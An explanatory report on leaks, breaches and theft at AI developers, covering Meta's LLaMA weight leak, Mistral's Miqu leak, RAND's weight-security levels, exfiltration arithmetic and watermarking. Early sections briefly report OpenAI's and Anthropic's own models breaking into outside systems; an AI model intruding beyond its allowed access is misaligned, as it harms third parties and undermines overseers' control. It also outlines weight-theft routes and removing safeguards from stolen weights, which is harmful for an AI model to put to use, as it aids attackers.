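# Weight leaks, breaches and secret theft at AI developers, and how they became public

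## What an AI developer can lose, and who can be told

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models keep much of their work secret, including the finished models, the methods behind them and the designs of the computers that run them. Since 2023, several of these companies have lost some of those secrets to leakers, hackers and their own staff. Meta's LLaMA language model leaked onto the open internet in 2023. The same year, an intruder got into the internal forum of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI chip secrets. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers.

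The public learned of these losses in different ways. Whoever leaked LLaMA published the files. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its loss for more than a year, until the press reported it. The Google case became public through a criminal prosecution, and Hugging Face announced its own break-in.

A *leak* happens when someone with legitimate access makes material available, or when the company does so by mistake. A *breach* happens when someone gains access to a company's systems or material without permission. Either can also involve what the law calls theft of a *trade secret*, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

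### What a thief can do with each asset

*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a US research institute with long ties to national security work, compares the costs of training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from them.

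A developer whose weights are stolen can also lose the model's safeguards. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the limits on what a commercial model will do are in the weights, so a thief could remove those limits and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

Weights are also easy to carry. Take a model of 65 billion weights, the size of the largest LLaMA, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight:

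65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 billion bytes = 130 gigabytes (GB)

A one-terabyte portable drive can hold seven copies of the file, and a connection that sends one gigabit per second can transfer one copy in about 17 minutes. A *quantised model*, a copy that uses fewer bits for each weight, is smaller and only slightly less accurate. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 33 GB, which fits on a phone.

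The leading models are bigger than that. In 2024 RAND put them in the terabytes and said their size helps the defender, since a copy that large is easier to notice or block. One of its proposals was therefore to physically limit the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world. Copying out a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 185 days over a link capped at one megabit per second. A thief who first quantises the file to a quarter of its size can cut that to 46 days, so the cap mostly gives people more time to notice the theft.

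The best-known losses of weights so far are leaks. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two were LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks by an international group of experts, records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent if the leaked files came from people who had received them legitimately, as both apparently did. Meta and Mistral had used *restricted release*, which means giving a model only to approved users under terms that forbid sharing it. After such a leak, a developer has few tools. A *watermark*, a hidden mark in a copy of a model, can show whose copy leaked. A *takedown notice* is a copyright demand that a website remove hosted material,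 usually under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival asks the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Kelley (2026) reported in September, in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, that US intelligence and security agencies had publicly accused China of doing this on a large scale.

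*Source code* is the software that trains models, serves them to customers or makes up a product such as a coding assistant. Rivals can learn a developer's methods and plans from it. Intruders can search it for flaws and for passwords that programmers left in it. By one count that RAND cites, 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the hosting site GitHub contain an unprotected password or key.

*Research ideas* may be worth more than any single model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, notes that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It contrasts stolen weights, which let a thief use one model immediately, with a stolen method, which lets a thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers build better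 models generation after generation. A thief without those resources could still sell the method to someone who has them. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have gained no usable model, but would have improved every language model they trained from then on.

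Ideas are also much harder to protect. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and experts in the 2026 study thought that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call. A staff forum is therefore a more valuable target than it might seem.

Chip and data-centre designs take more work to use. A company with the drawings for an AI chip still has to find a factory that can make it and write the software to run it, so the likely thief is a well-funded rival or a state.

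A leak of *customer data* harms people outside the company, and it can lead to breaches at other companies. RAND gives the example of an employee whose password leaked in a breach of LinkedIn. The employee had used the same password elsewhere, and in 2012 hackers used it to reach user credentials at Dropbox. Only the owner of a password can stop reusing it, and they have no reason to if they haven't heard about the leak.

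### How the material gets out

For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. A method generally made the list if the researchers found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several reported cases that had never become public. The categories extend to armed break-in and military takeover. Four routes matter most for the losses that have become public.

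Insiders already have access, and an outsider can bribe or blackmail them, or plant one through a job application. RAND's experts disagreed on much else but agreed that insiders were a serious risk. The 2026 study added former employees and *elicitation* (getting someone to talk), and its participants worried most about human sources.

Intruders mostly use simple, familiar methods. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and Nvidia by deceiving people. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a competitor's AI.

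Suppliers give attackers more ways into a company. Thieves reached the customer records of the US retailer Target through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. The equivalent for an AI developer is the outside firm that supplies people to label training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at such firms obtained a key to Anthropic models they were not supposed to use, though no weights left the company.

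Files can also leak by mistake, without a thief. A wrong setting can put a file on the open internet, and a forgotten second copy may lack the protections of the original. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study judged that even the weakest attacker on RAND's scale, an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 to spend, could use exposed passwords and wrong settings.

That scale has five steps. The third covers insiders and groups of about ten professionals with several months and $1 million. The fifth is a state operation with some 1,000 specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion. RAND's five security levels match these steps, so a company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

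Parts of the 2024 account are out of date. Its cost figures describe models several generations old, and the 2026 study extends the list to 44 methods, six of them new, for stealing ideas. A more awkward problem is that RAND measures attackers in people, months and money, and AI lets attackers do more with each. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who work faster, against more targets, with fewer resources. The levels are still the common standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026, cites two people familiar with the matter who place both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection carries limited weight, because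 Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods.

### Who can be told

*Disclosure* means telling someone who didn't already know. A company can disclose a loss to its staff and still keep it from everyone else, so the word means little unless we also know who was told.

| Audience | What it can do with the news |
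|---|---|
| Staff | Change passwords, stop using a compromised tool, watch for suspicious approaches; also talk to the press |
| Board | Question the managers, pay for better security, order an outside investigation |
| Customers | Cancel exposed keys, search their own records for intruders, take their business elsewhere |
| Police and intelligence services | Trace and charge the culprit, match the attack against others they know of |
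| Regulator | Check whether the company obeyed the law, penalise it, warn similar companies |
| Public | Judge the company; lets rivals look for the same weakness, lawmakers act, and attackers read along |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that governments hold classified intelligence about hostile hackers that AI developers cannot see. A developer that reports an attack to the authorities may therefore learn who was behind it. Developers can also inform selected audiences, whether or not they tell the public. Anthropic says that in the cases in its September report, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, as well as publishing an account.

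Some governments, though, may use what they are told for their own ends. RAND describes a Chinese law that requires people who find an unknown software flaw to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, and cites reports that the state then uses such flaws in attacks.

### Four questions, and what a single case can settle

Four questions bring out what the news of a loss did:

1. Who learned of it, and when?
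2. What could attackers gain from the news?
3. What could defenders or victims do with it?
4. What did the company or lawmakers change?

Dates matter in the first question because a warning quickly becomes less useful. Customers who hear on the day of a breach can cancel a key before anyone uses it, but if they hear a year later they can only find out what happened.

Details of a security failure help attackers more than the news that something was lost. Announcing that someone copied a company's chip designs helps no one break in, but naming a setting that leaves its servers open shows attackers how to get in until the company changes it. Ordinary software has the same problem. RAND notes that attackers exploited flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products within days of the repair becoming available, because a published repair also shows where the flaw was. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software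 that protects much of the web's traffic, did much of its damage after the announcement, on machines whose owners had not yet installed the fix. This is a reason to repair a weakness before announcing it, at least where the company can repair it by itself. The same reasoning does not apply to leaked weights, because the developer has nothing left to repair.

Breach disclosures help defenders most when they are specific enough to act on. A company can do nothing useful if it learns only that a rival "experienced a security incident", but if it learns that the rival lost data through a supplier they share, it can check its own account with that supplier the same afternoon.

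It is usually easy to list what changed after a disclosure, but much harder to tell whether the disclosure caused it. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic announced intrusions by its own models (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates that announcement to 30 July and traces the three incidents to a wrong setting in an outside firm's test environment. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's, but we can't know what would have happened without it. Anthropic might have found the same incidents a month later in a routine check, or never.

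Between 2023 and 2026, AI models became far more valuable and far better at hacking, and governments took a much closer interest in them. A developer that tightened its security after a leak in those years therefore had several reasons to do so, and even the developer probably could not have said how much each one mattered.

The sample of known cases is also skewed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A loss that a company keeps secret for good never reaches the press or the courts, so in every known case the secrecy eventually failed. Known cases can therefore make secrecy look more futile than it is. They may also make it look safer than it is, because a customer whose stolen key was used for fraud will often never learn where the thief got it.

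Some effects are easier to attribute to an incident than others. When a takedown notice names a leaked file, the leak plainly caused the notice. When a customer cancels a key on the day a warning arrives, the link is nearly as clear. A law that passes two years after an incident has many causes. A senator who cites the incident in a speech shows that it was useful as an argument, but not that the bill would have failed without it.

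## Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023: published by the leaker

Meta announced the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Its appeal was its strong performance for its size. According to the paper *LLaMA* (2023), the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. That version also ran on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work.

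OpenAI, Google and Microsoft let people use their newest models online but did not release the weights. Meta wanted researchers to have LLaMA's weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the model was licensed for noncommercial research, and Meta would decide case by case which applicants from academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories got access.

The restriction lasted about a week before a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the files. Torrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time, and gives the user's name as "llamanon". Someone soon proposed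 adding the torrent link to LLaMA's official GitHub page to "save bandwidth". The proposal included Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process.

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones for The Verge and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and added, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". It also defended sharing models with researchers, as it had done before. This was an odd defense, since the strategy had failed within days. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

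### How one recipient undid the restriction

Applicants filled in a form, and Meta sent those it approved a link to download the files from its servers. Once downloaded, the files, about 235 GB for all four models, could be copied like any others. Meta could disable the link but could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

In the transcript of an interview with The Verge that he posted as shawwn (2023), Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, recalls growing impatient with the slow torrent and looking through the pieces that had already arrived. He found the leaker's own download link, which still worked, and published it with a download script. For a short time, anyone could download LLaMA from Meta's own servers in about 20 minutes. Meta closed the link within two hours, but this achieved little. At 2:43 that morning shawwn, in *llama-dl*, told users that he was already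 copying the files to Cloudflare, a web hosting company, and the copy was ready some 90 minutes after he began. Presser was proud of what he had done and is not a neutral witness, but the time-stamped notes on his page fit his account.

The number of recipients mattered as much as the care with which Meta chose them. Suppose each recipient has one chance in a thousand of passing the files on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is

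1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10% for 100 recipients, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and Meta has not published the number it approved. The demand was certainly large: by July, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests. Reddit users also reported that Meta granted access without asking much, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak*. If many of those requests succeeded, a leak was close to certain even with honest applicants on the whole.

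Nobody outside Meta can say with confidence who the leaker was. Presser thought it was an approved outsider, not an employee, because Meta sent links of that kind to applicants. He also expected Meta to identify the person by checking the link against its records. Analytics India Magazine likewise reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, and saw no sign in the first days that Meta had acted on it. But the link would identify only the person who received it, who might have shared it with a friend, had it stolen, or applied under a false name, which would fit Meta's remark about people circumventing the process. An impostor would be closer to an intruder than to an approved researcher who leaked the weights in violation of the terms.

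The link may also have been Meta's only way to trace the copy. If Di Ferrante's comparison was exact, Meta had not watermarked each recipient's weights differently, and the leaker could have removed the evidence by deleting one file.

### The takedown notices

People who took LLaMA from the torrent had never agreed to Meta's licence, so Meta relied on copyright. From 6 March it sent takedown notices over copies that users had uploaded to Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, posted the text of one notice, which called the upload an "unauthorized distribution". He also told users not to upload the weights. The page named in the notice was probably on Hugging Face, since Delangue posted it, although VICE described it as a GitHub page.

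On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against Presser's project, llama-dl, through a contractor called OpSec Online. The project contained the script, which by then fetched the weights from Presser's copy on Cloudflare, but not LLaMA itself. Meta nevertheless named the model as the copyrighted work in the notice, and asked GitHub to cut off access and take action against the account holder.

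Other users had made their own copies of the project on GitHub, known as forks. The contractor stated that it had reviewed a representative number of them and believed that all or most infringed in the same way. When a complainant alleged this about a network of more than 100 repositories (project folders), GitHub treated the notice as covering them all. It therefore applied Meta's notice to 403 repositories, including the original. These were copies of a script, so the number doesn't show how many people had the model. Anthropic used the same kind of notice in 2026, when source code for its programming tool Claude Code leaked.

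Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarized a Business Insider report. GitHub says it restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. It restored the project, and Meta seems to have taken no further legal step.

So no court decided whether copyright covers model weights, and Meta had reasons to avoid the question. GitHub warns complainants in its guide that copyright generally does not protect facts, data or web addresses. Weights are numbers that a computer calculates from text, and a judge might have treated them the same way. Losing would have weakened Meta's control over every later model, and anyone could have rewritten the disputed script in an afternoon. Copyright was also an awkward subject for Meta because Presser had compiled Books3, a dataset of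 books from a pirate library, and Meta later admitted in court to using portions of it to train Llama (Copyhype, 2024).

Copies stayed available throughout. The notice to GitHub did not affect the torrent or the files on Cloudflare, and at least one person kept a copy of Presser's project on a server outside GitHub. The project was back on GitHub in 2024. Late that year Hugging Face still hosted *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a converted copy of the smallest model from Neko-Institute-of-Science, with a torrent link for the other sizes. The notices probably put off some casual users but could not have stopped anyone who knew how to search for a torrent.

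### What people built, and with whose copy

LLaMA was hard to use at first. It continued whatever text a user typed, and nobody had trained it to hold a conversation. Early testers on Twitter thought it was bad. Presser traced much of the trouble to the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the output too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. By 7 March he had shared a corrected version. He had the files through the leaker's link, so his work depended on the leak.

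Hardware was the next obstacle, and quantisation removed much of it. The largest LLaMA was 130 GB, too big for the memory of any single GPU, but at 8 bits per weight it needed only 65 GB. One user, whom shawwn quotes on the script's page, ran it that way on a single 80 GB GPU rented for $1.50 an hour. Others ran the smallest model on a gaming card or an ordinary desktop processor. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from spring 2023, describes the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop.

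The free program llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on ordinary computers, let many people repeat these experiments. In April one of its contributors, Justine (2023), described a faster way for it to load the weights from disk and told new users to request the files from Meta. The program contained no weights and worked equally well with approved and leaked copies. Many early users presumably had the leaked files, but nobody counted how many.

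Stanford University's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, did not use the torrent. VentureBeat reported in June 2023 that Meta had approved Stanford's access to LLaMA. The researchers kept to the terms and withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta.

By 19 April, other people were already building on Vicuna, another chat model derived from LLaMA. Willison (2023) wrote that day about LLaVA, which joined Vicuna to a model that processes images. The source of Vicuna's copy of LLaMA is less well documented than the source of Stanford's.

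The most notorious early product built on LLaMA was BasedGPT, a chatbot that users prompted into producing hate speech. Its creator, the software engineer Alfredo Ortega, used 4chan, which suggests a link to the leak, but he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process had allowed the kind of use that critics feared from the leak.

VentureBeat later credited the leak, rather than Meta's release, with first giving developers around the world full access to a GPT-class model. That seems right for hobbyists and small companies, who could not have got academic approval or would have had to wait for it. University work such as Alpaca would have gone ahead anyway, so the leak's main effect was to quickly give more people access.

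### Was it dangerous?

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually with a fake message. A language model can write thousands of these messages, each tailored to its victim, and no company monitors how the model is used when it runs on the criminal's own computer.

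Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a broader worry in remarks quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. He argued that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed one raised the odds of someone finding a dangerous ability in it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to models that it keeps to itself, though the argument does not depend on that. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought that the failed restriction had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", because the general public still had no easy access while any malicious person who went looking could get it.

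Defenders of openness replied that earlier predictions of a wave of AI misuse had not come true. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that there seemed to be no documented cases, though they excluded AI-written spam websites and student cheating, which they did not consider malicious. Presser pointed to GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first held back as too dangerous in 2019 and which had done no large-scale harm since. He accepted that a future model might be too dangerous to release but did not think LLaMA was. Di Ferrante worried that if only a few companies could run capable models, everyone else would depend on them.

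Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own models, supported openness but criticised the leak. She thought it would damage trust between companies and academics and make people less willing to release anything.

The disagreement is largely about how much a leaked model helps a criminal who already has other tools. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built a widely used spam filter and ran a company that made open models, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because cheaper methods existed. His point is persuasive for bulk spam, which relies on volume, but less so for a message written to deceive one particular person, where most of the work is writing well.

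Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that the release had made little difference, since a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates had published a better model with 40 billion weights. That was a fair description of June 2023, but it applies less to March, when LLaMA was the most powerful language model the public could download.

Both sides agreed that nobody could take the files back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user or change the model after someone misuses it. Meta could do neither with the leaked copies of LLaMA, so any harm that the optimists had failed to foresee would be permanent.

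### The senators' letter

On 6 June, US senators Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). A central point of their letter was that the spread of the weights could not be reversed. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix flaws. But they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and complained that Meta had handed out LLaMA with few protections, should have known that it would spread, and appeared not to have assessed the risk.

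Their main example was a request for a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is accurate but a little unfair, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and Meta had released LLaMA as raw material for research. Most people could also easily write that note themselves.

The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent the model from spreading, and whether it had tracked misuse or sent takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead of sending them the files. They wanted answers by 15 June.

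Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff at a company-wide meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta does not appear to have published a written reply. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the letter would work as a threat even without a law behind it. Still, the press reported the following week that Meta was preparing to let businesses use the next version.

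### The evidence of misuse

Three months after the leak, the senators cited two troubling uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca, partly because it gave false answers. Neither was fraud on the scale Ladish predicted, and the Alpaca case did not involve the leaked files. The senators wrote that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen".

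No spam or phishing campaign has been publicly traced to the leaked copy, but a moderate amount of AI-written fraud in spring 2023 could easily have gone unattributed. Spam messages are not labeled with the model that wrote them. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with Meta, and Meta has published nothing to suggest that it was looking for such misuse.

The leak could also have made a difference for only a short time. The torrent appeared on 3 March, and on 18 July, 137 days later, Meta gave away a newer model. Anyone who used a Meta model for fraud after that did not need the leaked one. The evidence is consistent with little harm in those months, or with some harm that nobody could see. It rules out only the version of the warning in which a flood of recognisable LLaMA spam followed the leak.

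### Did the leak cause Llama 2?

Meta released Llama 2, including its weights, free for research and business use. Meta (2023) justified this by saying that openness would spread the benefits of AI and make the models safer, because outside developers and researchers could test them and quickly fix the problems they found. It mentioned the 100,000 requests for the first model and the work people had done with it, but not the leak.

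Much of Meta's reasoning for openness predated the leak, though the timing also fits a company making the best of a loss. On the day Meta announced LLaMA, Zuckerberg wrote that it was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported. The New York Times (2023) describes an earlier argument inside the company. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted to publish its models so that outside developers would improve them and help Meta catch up with its rivals. Zuckerberg came to agree, while the legal and policy teams resisted. GZERO Media (2024) also traces the open approach to frustration at the attention ChatGPT was getting, and reports that the lawyers warned of trouble with regulators. Access by application looks like a compromise between the two camps, though neither account describes it that way.

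If that is right, the leak may have mattered because it tested the lawyers' warning. Anyone could get the model, and Meta faced some bad press and a stern letter, while outsiders improved the model for free. This would have helped the people who already wanted open release. The account is plausible, but no published reporting attributes the argument to an executive. Meta also had a reason not to credit the leak, since doing so would have meant admitting that its controls had failed.

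In June, Zuckerberg publicly defended openness on different grounds, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that the models were still too limited for it to be a serious danger. He said that, as a result, "the equities balance strongly in my view towards doing this more openly", as quoted by Analytics India Magazine. He allowed that this might change if companies came close to superintelligence.

The leak therefore did not set Meta's direction. It may have brought the open release forward or made the terms more generous, though the public record is not enough to tell by how much. At Meta, it clearly did not cause the retreat that Biderman feared. It also did not commit the company to openness permanently, since Willison (2026) greeted Meta's 2026 release of Muse Glimmer as a return to open weights.

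### What was left to disclose

The leaker had told everyone at once, so Meta could not choose who learned of the leak or gain time by staying silent. Confirming it gave criminals nothing they could not already download, and it did little to help defenders. Banks and email companies could expect more convincing fake messages, but they had no flaw to repair or stolen password to cancel. Outsiders such as Di Ferrante provided the useful verification by telling users that the files were genuine.

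Meta could still have published how many people it had approved, how it had checked them, and whether it had traced the link in the torrent. That would have embarrassed Meta, but it would not have helped spammers. It would have given other developers a real figure to use instead of the one-in-a-thousand guess when they decided how many people to trust with a model. Less than a year later, a copy of Miqu, a model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 and given to selected customers, was also on the internet.

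## Mistral's Miqu model, 2024: confirmed by the company

Arthur Mensch and two colleagues founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and the company quickly became known for releasing models that anyone could download, including Mistral 7B and its successor Mixtral. It sold access to its strongest model, Mistral Medium, but did not release the weights.

Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without crediting Mistral. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. Users tested the model and argued about its origin for the next three days. On 31 January Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was his company's, in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced.

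The public learned more from Mensch's confirmation of the Miqu leak than from Meta's confirmation of the LLaMA leak. Anyone with an approved copy of LLaMA could check the leaked files against it, but only Mistral, its customers and the leaker had anything to compare Miqu with.

### Why users suspected Mistral

The first clue was on the uploader's page, which specified the same prompt layout that Mistral used. A chat model is trained to receive the user's text in a particular layout, with markers showing where a question begins and ends, and it tends to answer worse if the layout is wrong. Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*, noted that several people on Hugging Face had pointed out the match. The clue was weak by itself, since anyone can train a model on Mistral's layout.

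Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether the name Miqu stood for "MIstral QUantized", though he added that nobody knew for sure.

The test scores were stronger evidence of a leak. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral in most of the first tests that users ran. It beat Mistral Medium in some, and in one it beat every model except GPT-4. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of developers' online chat, gives it 84.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and 74 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Enthusiasts ran these tests in a hurry, so the exact scores may be inaccurate. But very few organisations could have trained a model that good, and most of them had no reason to upload it under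 a false name.

Some users also thought that Miqu's answers read like Mistral Medium's. This comparison is useful if the tester sets both models to always choose the most likely next word, because two copies of one model will then produce nearly the same text, and close relatives will often share long passages. But a model trained on Mistral Medium's answers would also sound like it, so users could not tell from the resemblance whether Miqu was Mistral's own work or an imitation.

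### What Mensch disclosed

Mensch blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the file as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He said training had finished on the day Mistral 7B came out. Mistral dates that release to 27 September 2023, so the model was four months old when it leaked.

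If Mensch was right, this was a leak rather than a breach, because the employee had legitimate access. He did not name the employee or the customer. He also did not mention Mistral Medium, although XAGI Labs treats the connection as confirmed in its title.

He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which seems slightly inconsistent with "a few selected customers". Both descriptions could be accurate if each customer let many of its own people use the files. If five customers each gave 50 engineers access, and each engineer had the one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking used to illustrate the LLaMA case, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. A developer that counts only its customers can therefore badly underestimate how many people it is trusting.

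The part of Mensch's post most likely to embarrass Mistral was the disclosure that it had served its first customers with a model built on Meta's Llama 2. Investors and European politicians valued the company as a maker of its own models. Meta's licence let businesses use Llama 2, so building on it was probably allowed, and Mensch presented it as a stopgap. He could have confirmed the leak without mentioning Llama 2, but people already examining the weights might well have worked it out, so he had little to lose by disclosing it.

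As with LLaMA, the confirmation gave attackers nothing new. Users learned from it that the model was genuine, and businesses learned that they had no permission to use it.

### How 140 gigabytes became 44

At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. The leaked copy used about 5 bits per weight, which reduces the size to about 44 GB.

A 5-bit number can take only 32 values, too few to represent all the model's weights accurately with a single scale. Quantisation software therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. For example, if a block's weights lie between −0.31 and 0.31, the software places 32 evenly spaced steps across that range, 0.02 apart, and stores only the number of the step nearest each weight. Counting from 0, a weight of 0.1234 becomes step 22, which stands for 0.13, an error of 0.0066. The error can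 never exceed half a step, or 0.01. The file must also store each block's scale, so it is slightly larger than 43.75 GB.

Most of these errors cancel out when the model adds up thousands of weights at a time, which is why Miqu still scored so well. Two high-end gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each are just enough to run it. A developer that gives its customers only quantised copies therefore withholds very little.

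Some people still wanted a 16-bit version to train the model further. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, often far smaller than a 5-bit step, so rounding would erase most of those changes. A user called 152334H therefore converted the file back. The conversion turns step 22 into 0.13 and stores it in 16 bits, which brings the file back to 140 GB. It cannot recover 0.1234, because the leaked copy no longer contained that number. Labonne called the result a "good unquantized version", which was accurate about the format but not the precision.

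Users then built on 152334H's version. One popular result was Midnight Miqu, a model for writing fiction made by blending Miqu's weights with those of another Llama 2 derivative. Blending works only when two models have the same layout and a common ancestor, so Mistral's shortcut of starting from Llama 2 made its leaked model more useful to hobbyists. Labonne's prediction that improved versions would overtake GPT-4 "pretty soon" was optimistic.

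### What the watermark could prove

Mistral has not published how it marked the model. One well-known method is to train a model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question. Another is to hide a pattern in the weights.

Suppose a developer marks each customer's copy by picking 10,000 of the 70 billion weights and adding 0.001 to some and subtracting 0.001 from others, following a secret list that is different for each customer. The changes are too small to affect the answers. If someone then quantises the copy with the steps of 0.02 described above, rounding shifts a typical weight by about 0.006, six times as much as the mark, so no single weight is enough to identify the customer. But the developer has the original weights and the list, so it can measure how far each of the 10,000 weights has moved, count the movement as positive when its direction matches the list and negative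 when it doesn't, and take the average. The marks contribute about 0.001 to that average. The rounding errors are random, and averaging over 10,000 of them reduces their effect by a factor of √10,000, or 100, to about 0.00006, so the mark is some 17 times larger than the noise. The list for any other customer would give an average close to zero.

A mark like this can survive quantisation, and if each customer's mark is different, it can be strong evidence that a file came from one particular customer's copy. If Mistral put the same mark in every copy, it would show only that the model was Mistral's. Even a unique mark cannot identify the person who leaked the file, because everyone at the customer has the same copy. Identifying that person requires the customer's own access records or a confession.

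Nothing public shows that the watermark identified the leaker. Mensch mentioned it in brackets and did not say that anyone had used it. In the three days before he replied, Mistral could have checked the watermark or telephoned a handful of customers. Somebody had probably spoken to the employee or the employer, because Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic" and a watermark can't reveal motive. Mistral may have checked the watermark first to decide whom to call. Mentioning it was useful in any case, since every other customer now knew that Mistral might be able to trace a copy.

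### Why Mistral left the files up

Mistral is not known to have sent a takedown notice, whereas Meta had sent a series of them over LLaMA. A comment under Mensch's name on the Hugging Face page suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution". VentureBeat and The Decoder both took the comment as a joke, and The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed.

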